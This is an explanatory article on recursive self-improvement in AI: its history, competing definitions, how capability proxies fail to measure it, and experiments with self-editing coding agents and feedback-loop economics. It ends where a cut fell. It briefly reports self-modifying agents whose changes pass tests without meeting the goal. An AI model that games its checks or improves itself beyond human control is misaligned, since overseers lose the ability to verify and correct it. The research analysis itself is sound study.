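# Recursive self-improvement in AI and whether measures of capability can detect it

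## What recursive self-improvement means and what it would take to measure it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's abilities help produce a more capable AI system, whose abilities then help produce the next one. The idea dates from the 1960s. For most of the time since, it was a topic for philosophy and speculative computer science, because no program could do much of the work of building better programs. Companies that build large language models now have those models write code and run experiments for the next generation, and people disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Some of them disagree about facts, but a good deal of the disagreement is about words, since authors use the term for at least four different things, and evidence that one is happening can leave it unclear whether the others are.

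### From Good's machine to seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that engineers might first build a machine with no more native intelligence than a lizard, then spend far more to build one that matched a human baby. For a little more money, they could build one that matched the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "explosive" progress from there, far faster than any science had yet seen, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it.

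The widely quoted version of the argument comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

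The word "unquestionably" weakens Good's argument more than the missed date does. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take a very long time to do it, and the next improvement might be harder to find. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good's definition does not guarantee this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in economic terms. Good's explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find, or if the machines run short of something they cannot supply themselves.

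Good's account starts with a machine already above human level, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed starting with a much less capable one. In a mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. LessWrong's reference entry *Seed AI* describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and reaches or passes human level over many rewrites without human help. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread through Yudkowsky's writings, and Cunningham and colleagues think it may have originated there.

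*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that a program that rewrites itself differs from other technologies that help people invent more technology. People used the gains from agriculture, science and computers to make further discoveries, but nobody could use them to get a bigger brain or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to add hardware and improve its own basic algorithms. Yudkowsky concludes that its growth curve should be much steeper than the human one. The comparison establishes that an AI would have an additional way to use its gains, but not how much improvement would result, which Yudkowsky treats as an open question.

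### One term, four uses

In a note from METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper classify what people currently mean by "recursive self-improvement". They find that everyone means some feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but people differ on how much feedback is needed for the term to apply.

The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement is *any feedback at all*. The note places the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong in this category. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has plainly been under way for a long time. But the definition covers nearly everything, including the use of computers to design computers, which engineers have done for decades.

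A narrower use of the term requires *the improver itself* to improve. The improver is whatever produces the changes in a round of development, which may be a program, a model, a research team or a mix of these. In a seed AI, the improver and the thing improved are one program. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls this "hard RSI", and gives the deliberately unrealistic example of a language model that swaps out parts of its own network for parts of a different kind while keeping its memories and goals. In what the post calls "easy RSI", AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs. The boundary of the "self" is less clear than the seed AI picture suggests. Good had already remarked that if machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

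Other authors reserve the term for *feedback strong enough to accelerate growth*. METR's researchers cite the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who requires growth faster than exponential. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has described a "prosaic" version in which AI laboratories get a compounding speed-up in productivity.

The most demanding use of "recursive self-improvement" is for *fully autonomous succession*, where an AI system can design and develop its own successor with no human in the process. Marina Favaro and Clark use the term this way in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They write that "we are not there yet" and that reaching this point is not inevitable. Clark elsewhere calls this the "maximalist" version.

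The confusion has practical effects. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of AI speeding up AI research, and told readers this process is known as recursive self-improvement. Within weeks, Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, said that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, which can be true even if AI is speeding up AI research.

The four uses do not form a single scale with full autonomy at the top. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still see progress slow because the remaining ideas were harder, or it could speed up while keeping people in charge of every project. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define the automation of research and the acceleration of progress separately, and avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. The broad sense is still useful, as long as a claim that the loop exists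 is not taken to imply how strong or autonomous it is.

### Four claims that evidence has to separate

A hypothetical laboratory has a fixed staff and stock of chips. It trains a new model each year and uses the current model to look for ways to train the next one with less compute.

An AI system can get better at tasks without getting better at improving AI systems. Suppose this year's model beats last year's at translation and law exams, but when the staff ask each model to cut the cost of a training run, both find the same 10 percent saving.

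Suppose instead that the new model has *got better at improving systems* and finds savings twice as fast as the old one. But the easy savings are gone, and those that remain take twice as much work. The laboratory halves its training costs this year, just as it did last year, so progress is no faster. If the remaining savings took three times the work, progress would slow despite the better model. Yudkowsky calls the pessimistic end of this range the "intelligence fizzle", where each extra unit of thought yields so little that the reinvested gains soon shrink to almost nothing.

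Suppose the cost of reaching a given quality falls by a factor of two in the first year, three in the second, four in the third and five in the fourth, with the same people and the same chips. After four years, the cost is 1/120 of its starting level. This is *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs. The condition about inputs matters because real laboratories do not hold theirs fixed. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and such growth can speed up progress even if AI models contribute nothing.

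Even this laboratory never produces an *intelligence explosion* as Cunningham and colleagues define it, which requires capability to reach infinity in finite time. However long the laboratory runs, the cost on any given date is some finite fraction of the original. Capability would reach infinity on paper if the first halving of cost took twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, with each halving bringing a matching gain in capability, because an endless series of halvings would fit inside two years. No physical system does this forever, so the infinity mostly marks the point where the equations no longer apply.

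Some writers use "explosion" for something less extreme. Yudkowsky compares it to the first nuclear reactor, where *k* was the average number of neutrons that each neutron went on to produce. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies away. Enrico Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky uses "intelligence explosion" for the case where the corresponding return on thought is far above one. Yet a constant *k* with rounds of constant length gives a constant doubling time, which is ordinary exponential growth and which Cunningham and colleagues would not count as acceleration. The reactor also shows how much the length of a round matters. The doubling took two minutes only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out immediately, the same *k* would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. Similarly, each round of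 improvement takes longer for an AI that needs new chip factories than for one that needs only new code.

### Inputs and proxies

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, and it doubles when the compute needed halves. One simple gauge, used by Cunningham and colleagues, is the cost of training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Better methods cut that cost by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

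*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A laboratory that uses ten times the training compute, with methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. This calculation is convenient but somewhat too simple, because it assumes that a better method helps models of every size equally. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

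Those quantities describe what goes into a model. To measure what a model can do, researchers mostly use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model gets a real codebase and bug report, and its fix counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A benchmark with scores that high is saturated, which means researchers can no longer use it to distinguish a good model from a better one.

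A benchmark score is a *capability proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of an ability that researchers cannot measure directly. The two most discussed proxies are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent.

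Any proxy can stop tracking the ability it stands for. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that tests favour problems whose answers a computer can check, and that developers now train models on such problems. Rising scores may therefore be weak evidence of the other abilities that self-improvement would need. The objection applies more to deciding which question to pursue, or noticing that an approach has failed and starting again, than to programming, which is both checkable and central to building AI, as Salvaggio grants.

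### The measurement problem

Even a perfect proxy would measure only a model's level of capability at one time. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. These figures don't measure recursion, which is how much one model's abilities added to the abilities of the next. For Cunningham and colleagues, the core question is how much the next generation's capabilities rise if a model's capabilities rise by one unit.

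A laboratory could produce the series four minutes, ninety minutes and twelve hours with people doing all the research and buying more chips every year, or with each model doing most of the work on its successor. Researchers could not distinguish these cases with a longer or more precise series of the same kind. They would need to know what the next model would have been like if the improver had been weaker and everything else had stayed the same. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it from experiments, company records or a model of how research works.

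What they need to estimate depends on the claim.

| Claim | What a measurement has to compare |
|---|---|
| Better at tasks | The scores of two models on the same tasks |
| Better at improving systems | What each model adds when it works on the same system, with the same staff and chips |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Rates of progress over several rounds, after subtracting the effect of growth in staff, chips and data |
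| Intelligence explosion | How the rate of progress changes as capability rises, projected beyond any level yet seen |

Favaro and Clark accept that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so they use internal data from their company, Anthropic. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Such figures are the main reason the question became pressing in 2026, and they leave little doubt that AI is now used to develop AI. But they measure use, and a laboratory can have AI write most of its code without learning how much this will improve its next model.

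METR estimated in November 2026, in an assessment that Salvaggio summarises, that Anthropic's scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance. Clark told Axios in May that an AI system would more likely than not be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028. As of August 2026, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Staff and models at a leading laboratory were therefore improving AI together, and a score for the model alone measures only part of that combined system.

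## Programs that rewrite themselves

Researchers can run a small program that edits its own code, run it again with the editing part frozen at its first version, and compare the results. They can't do this with a company, because nobody can rerun a year of its history with a weaker improver. Several groups have made the comparison with small programs, and an improver that had changed itself usually beat the frozen one. But all of these programs have important parts that they cannot edit, and the gains have so far shrunk with time.

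### Proof before every change

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. *Goedel Machines* describes a program that tries to maximize the reward it collects in an environment. The program includes a proof searcher, which starts from axioms describing the machine's own code and goal. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular rewrite of the code now would bring more expected reward than continuing with the current code. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches to that rewrite.

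The proof has to account for the time spent searching, because the machine could have used that time to collect reward. Keeping the present code also means continuing the search, which might find a better rewrite later, so a machine that switches has already proved that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites globally optimal, within the limits that Gödel's theorem places on what a formal system can prove. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, the proof searcher is also part of the code, so the machine can replace it like any other part.

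The guarantee covers any switch the machine makes, but if the searcher never finds a proof, the original code runs forever. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why proofs are so hard to find with the example of giving a testing tool to a program that uses a language model to write software. Whether this seemingly useful change helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool built for one setup may hinder the program in another. Nobody has axioms from which the answer follows. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that no procedure can decide, for every program and every change, whether the change is an improvement. Proofs remain possible in particular cases, but a machine may run for a very long time before finding one.

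### Testing in place of proof

The practical alternative is to make the change and see whether the new version does better. An early example with language models was the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues. It starts with a short program, the improver, which asks a language model for better versions of whatever code it receives. The researchers then give the improver its own code and judge each new version by the quality of the improved programs it produces. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey which also covers software, reports that with GPT-4, STOP's results on held-out tasks rose over a few rounds and the improved improver also worked on new tasks. With weaker models, the results got worse. Zelikman's group did not consider this full recursive self-improvement because the language model itself never changed.

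STOP tests an improver by having it improve other programs. This is the right test, but it takes a lot of computation because each candidate must do this work before anyone can score it. Most later systems are coding agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly and let it run commands and edit files. Researchers score these agents on ordinary programming tasks, which takes less computation. They hope that an agent that is better at programming will also be better at editing its own code.

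In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the best agent so far edits its own codebase, and the result joins the candidates for the next round. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as the first fully self-referential coding agent to remove the distinction between the agent that edits and the agent that does the tasks. Luo and colleagues report that in one run of fifteen rounds, accuracy on 50 tasks from SWE-bench rose from 17 to 53 percent. The same benchmarks were used to choose the agents and to report their performance, which tends to inflate the final figure.

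Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine to avoid a weakness of always editing the current best agent, which is that the search can get stuck. Their system keeps an archive of agents, beginning with a single one that has just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. A round on SWE-bench goes as follows:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a bug report.
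3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. A child that solves over 40 percent of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The choice of parent is random, but weighted. If *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has, its weight is

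w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves 60 percent but already has three children gets about 0.18, so the search is more than twice as likely to pick the weaker agent. Picking weaker agents turned out to be useful, since the line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored worse than their parents.

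After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 percent, though current models score far higher. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model stayed the same throughout each run, so the whole gain came from changes to the code around it. The edits let the agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage of text, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best. One edit made the agent try again whenever its solution changed only the test files. Human engineers had already made many similar changes, and the best human-designed open-source agent whose results SWE-bench's maintainers had reproduced scored 51 percent on the same 200 tasks.

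The agents could not edit the model's weights, the step in which o1 proposes a change, the rules of the archive or the tests. Their improvements also did not always carry over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agent evolved on SWE-bench with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 percent, against 19 percent for the starting agent with the same model. But on Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini for the tasks, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point with either of two Claude models. Some of the changes found on Polyglot probably compensated for weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

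### Freezing the improver

A rise from 20 to 50 percent does not show that the improver got better at making improvements, because an editor that never changes will also produce a better agent if it tries 80 edits and keeps the good ones.

To test whether the evolved agents were better at editing code, Zhang and colleagues ran the search again with the improver frozen. The search still picked parents from a growing archive, but the original agent made every edit to their code. If the evolved agents were better editors, the normal version should perform better than this one. The researchers also tried two other ways of choosing what to edit.

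| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Improver frozen | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version with a frozen improver gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system, so more than half of the improvement needed no recursion. The remaining 11 and 10 points are the evidence that the improver itself got better. The frozen version also made most of its progress early and then slowed down, while the full system kept finding better agents.

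In the same experiment, the evolved agents less often produced children that could no longer edit code, which is more direct evidence of editing skill. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the improver was frozen.

I would put more weight on the direction of these results than on their size. Both versions had the same number of rounds, but a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a frozen one about $10,000. Some of the extra money probably went to testing, since stronger children qualify for more tests, but nobody knows how well the frozen version would have done with the same budget. On Polyglot, the 10-point gap is five tasks out of 50. The gap looks larger than chance, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, though the paper gives no standard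 deviation for the frozen version.

The table also shows how much the system depended on a part it could not edit, the human-written rule for choosing parents. Replacing that rule with a greedy one hurt performance almost as much as freezing the improver, and keeping only the latest agent hurt it far more.

### High scorers and good ancestors

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both use high scores on programming tasks to select agents for further editing. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will become.

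They borrow a term from biology. An agent's *clade* consists of the agent and all its descendants. The quantity they care about, which they call clade-metaproductivity, is the score that the best member of the clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], taken over every agent a′ in the clade of a,

where U is the share of tasks an agent solves and E averages over the ways the rest of the search might go. Nobody can know this in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling results. It adds up all the tests that members of the clade have passed so far and divides by all the tests they have taken.

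Suppose a search has produced two agents, A and B, and each has had two children. Every agent has taken 20 tests.

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Pooled result | Best descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 31 of 60 (52%) | 50% |
| Agent B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 70% |

A search that uses only the parents' own scores would select A for editing, even though both of A's children did worse than A. The pooled result favours B, which scored lower than A but is the better ancestor.

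To test the idea on real searches, Wang and colleagues recorded the score of every agent's best descendant after each run, then measured how well that score could have been predicted. Including that descendant in the pooled result would have made the prediction look more accurate than it was, so they left out its whole branch, along with the agent's own tests. In the example, only the first child in each clade remains, so the prediction is 45 percent for A and 65 percent for B, which is still the right order.

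The correlation between an agent's own score and its best descendant's score was between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the system and the benchmark. Even at 0.44, an agent's own score accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in best descendants' scores. The pooled result correlated more strongly with the best descendant's score, at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

The exact correlations deserve some caution, partly because they give more weight to agents with more tests behind the prediction. Without that weighting, the pooled result has only a small lead on SWE-bench, at 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though its lead on Polyglot grows. Each system's correlation also comes from the agents that its own search produced, so the correlations don't compare different predictions about the same agents. Part of the mismatch may also be noise. An agent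 that has taken few tests can score well by luck, and pooling helps simply because it uses more tests.

An agent whose descendants perform well may not be a good editor, either. B might contain a half-finished tool that hurts its performance until one of its children completes it. Any editor, including a frozen one, could then improve B. The pooled result cannot distinguish this from skill at editing, and Luo and colleagues note that no one has compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a version in which a frozen agent makes all the edits.

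The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the pooled result to decide which agent to edit next. For each clade it draws a random number from a range centred near the pooled pass rate, then edits the agent whose clade draws the highest number. The range is wider for clades with fewer tests, so they can still be chosen. The method also stops testing agents that keep failing. The search adds agents only as the total number of tests grows, so that 800 tests allow about 55 agents, and new agents do not get a fixed batch of tests. As in the earlier systems, the edits change the code around the model but not the model's weights, the tests or the search rules.

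The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA each ran 800 tests from the same starting agent, which solved 40 percent of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent and SICA 50 percent. The first two differ by only two tasks, and each system had only one run. The difference in computing time is clearer, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. After a search with 8,000 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 40.1 percent of 207 tasks that the search had never used, compared with 34.8 percent for its starting agent.

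Wang and colleagues also prove that a program given exact values of clade-metaproductivity could do everything a Gödel machine does. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that researchers can repeat tests under identical conditions, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. Schmidhuber's machine had to use resources to find its proofs, so the theorem applies to a much easier problem than the one he posed.

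Self-improvement is awkward to measure because a new agent has no descendants yet, and researchers can learn how good an ancestor it is only by letting it produce some.

### Making the editor editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot change the human-written step that turns test logs into an instruction for the next edit. The design also depends on the tasks requiring the same skills as the editing. An agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at changing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove both restrictions.

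A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent can edit any of the program's code, including its own. At the start, the task agent makes only one call to a language model. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left. The model and the tests stay fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents is also fixed, and it again favours agents with high scores and few children.

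On Polyglot, the hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed them specifically for programming. They also improved at predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and at writing reward functions, which score how well a robot moves during training. Some meta agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

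Luo and colleagues compared a meta agent that could edit itself with a frozen version that could not, running each five times. On reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, the median test score was 0.372 with self-editing and 0.213 without it. The recursion made a large difference here, and the repeated runs make it harder to attribute that difference to one lucky search.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the improvers more directly. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, moved them to grading Olympiad-level mathematics, and froze their meta agents. They measured *improvement@k*, which is how much the best successor a frozen meta agent produces in *k* attempts improves on a common starting agent. They used separate validation tasks to choose the best successor. The transferred hyperagents achieved an improvement of 0.630, while the original hyperagent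 achieved none. When the researchers transferred the two parts separately, nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

This is much stronger evidence than a rising task score that the improver has become better, because it measures what the improver produces on a task it did not evolve on. But it does not account for how much computing the improver uses. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that two improvers may make the same number of attempts with very different amounts of computing. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

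### AlphaEvolve and the model underneath

All these programs depend on a language model that they cannot change. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, comes closer to changing one. Language models propose code, and other programs run and score each proposal. People choose the problem and supply the scoring program. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve to improve some of the code for training its Gemini models, which in turn write AlphaEvolve's proposals.

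AlphaEvolve's loop is less direct than a hyperagent's. AlphaEvolve edits the program it has been given, not its own search procedure, so Liu and colleagues class it with systems that improve an output. Faster training code reduces the computing time needed to train the next Gemini. It makes AlphaEvolve better at improving programs only if the company uses the time saved to train a more capable model and that model then proposes better code. People run most of this longer loop, and it takes far more time than one round of a program editing itself.

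### How long the gains last

A single comparison with a frozen improver can show that the improver got better, but not that it will keep getting better. The longest controlled comparison in the survey by Liu and colleagues concerns MetaRSI-v1, which revises its data, model and surrounding code, as well as the policies that govern those revisions. Its developers started two versions from the same point with equal budgets, one with an updated improver and one without. In the second term, the version with the updated improver gained 7.2 points and the other gained 4.9. Over five terms, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7.

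The updated improver stayed ahead, but the gains from each further term shrank in both versions. As in the hypothetical laboratory that ran out of easy savings, a better improver was not enough to speed up progress. The budget comparison also excludes the cost of updating the improver, which the developers count separately.

Other attempts have given smaller or less certain gains. SpecRSI trains its improver on the records of completed searches. Luo and colleagues report that, starting from the same program, the updated improver gained 6.9 points and the original 5.7, though some of the system's other comparisons involved unequal training resources. In AIDE², a fixed program made seven successful changes to an AI research agent, and these also helped on four benchmarks not used in the search. But the evolved agent was not measurably better at improving a research agent. When it took over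 the job of making the changes, it finished at 0.780, against 0.782 for the human-designed program. There were three runs of each, and the developers call the result inconclusive.

Reliable tests seem to matter a great deal. In a system called VERSE, an improver that revised itself without running its changes produced nothing better than the version it started with. When it did run them, it reached 41.05 percent on held-out programming tasks, compared with 39.20 percent for a fixed improver, in one run of each. But changes can pass their tests without achieving the goal. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robotics study in which changes kept passing their tests over 123 rounds, while the robot never succeeded at the target task.

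Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and MetaRSI-v1 give good reason to qualify the second conclusion, at least for research systems working on narrow sets of tasks, but they do not overturn the first. Nobody has yet shown an improver whose advantage over its frozen predecessor keeps growing with each round, once the resources spent on improving it are counted.

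## How AI capability feeds back into AI research

Without a frozen improver to compare against, anyone estimating the strength of a company's feedback loop has to work from its parts: how much models improve with better algorithms, how much research speeds up with better models, and how much algorithms improve with faster research. Cunningham and colleagues modeled these steps to find out when AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips. In their model, this requires a sum of elasticities to exceed one. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. Published estimates of the sum fall both above and below one, and much of the disagreement is about what would run short first.

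### Whether past discoveries help

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In their version, A stands for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour. The improvement that researchers make per year, written Ȧ, is

Ȧ = L^λ × A^φ.

The exponent λ is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to labour. Economists usually put it at or below one, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to past ones. Past improvements can make new ones easier to find by giving researchers better tools, or harder by using up the easy ideas, and φ combines both effects.

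Suppose a laboratory's algorithms have an efficiency of 100, and its staff raise that by 10 in a year, or 10 percent. Some years later, the same staff are working on algorithms with an efficiency of 400.

| φ | Added per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 40 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 80 | 20% |

When φ is 0.5, past discoveries help the staff add 20 a year instead of 10. But the total they are adding to is four times as large, so its growth rate has halved. With a fixed staff, the growth rate falls when φ is below one, stays constant when φ is exactly one, and rises when φ is above one.

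Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put φ well below one. These industries kept growing steadily only because they kept adding researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms also find φ too low for progress to speed up on its own.

### Closing the loop

AI adds a second route from past discoveries to new ones. With better algorithms, a company can train a more capable model on the same chips, and the model can then help find better algorithms. The strength of this route is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability brings 0.8 percent more new improvements, then 1 percent more efficiency comes back as 0.4 percent more improvements. The direct effect of past discoveries operates at the same time, so progress speeds up by itself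 when

φ + (response of capability to efficiency × response of new improvements to capability) > 1.

If φ is 0.4, the total in this example is 0.8. Research is faster than it would be without AI, but progress still slows down unless the company adds people or chips. If the response of new improvements to capability were 1.4 instead of 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

Even then, the acceleration might be hard to notice. If efficiency is tripling every year when the total reaches 1.1, the growth rate will be only about 12 percent higher a year later. If the elasticities never changed, efficiency in the equation would become infinite after about nine years, but in the early years the laboratory would just seem unusually successful.

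Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold from a different model. He concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop is amplifying itself. In the basic model, hiring people and buying chips speeds up progress but does not move a company across the threshold.

The condition also leaves out the revenue from better models. That revenue pays for more chips, which strengthens the loop, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this to work more slowly.

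### Putting numbers on the loop

To bring in data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute used for experiments into one quantity, research effort. This lets them rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The *return to research* is λ / (1 − φ), which accounts for both duplicated work and ideas becoming harder to find. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it can be calculated without estimating λ and φ separately. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return 1.

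They measure the *response of capability to efficiency* on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the score fitted from many benchmarks. Across models, tripling training compute is associated with a rise of about 7 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in the formula. They assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect as tripling compute.

The paper has almost no evidence on the response of effort to capability, so it calculates how large that response would have to be. The product of 1, 6.5 and the response must exceed one, so the response must exceed 0.154. The paper treats this as 15 percent more research effort for every ECI point, although compounding makes it nearer 17 percent. A year of research triples efficiency and adds about 7 points. With a return of 1, efficiency will triple again the next year only if effort has also tripled, so a gain of 7 points must triple effort.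 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have had to increase Anthropic's research effort by about 15 percent.

For comparison, the paper looks at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in a survey the company published in April 2026. That works out to about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach it.

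Fourfold is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper. Even if it were right, total research effort would rise by less than that, because people's work is only one part of it. One estimate cited in the paper is that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is also labour's share in producing research, quadrupling what people get done raises total effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent for each of the 16 points. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points came from a different model.

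Other weak inputs could push the result the opposite way. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In a 2026 estimate that covers everything developers do to improve a model, efficiency grows tenfold a year. If effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall below 8 percent, so the 9 percent would exceed it. But effort may be growing faster now that companies run so many coding agents, which would lower the return. No company publishes how it divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

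The 9 percent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the return over those 8 would have been 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore some evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over the whole period, but little evidence about the end of that period or about models released since.

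### If AI did all the research

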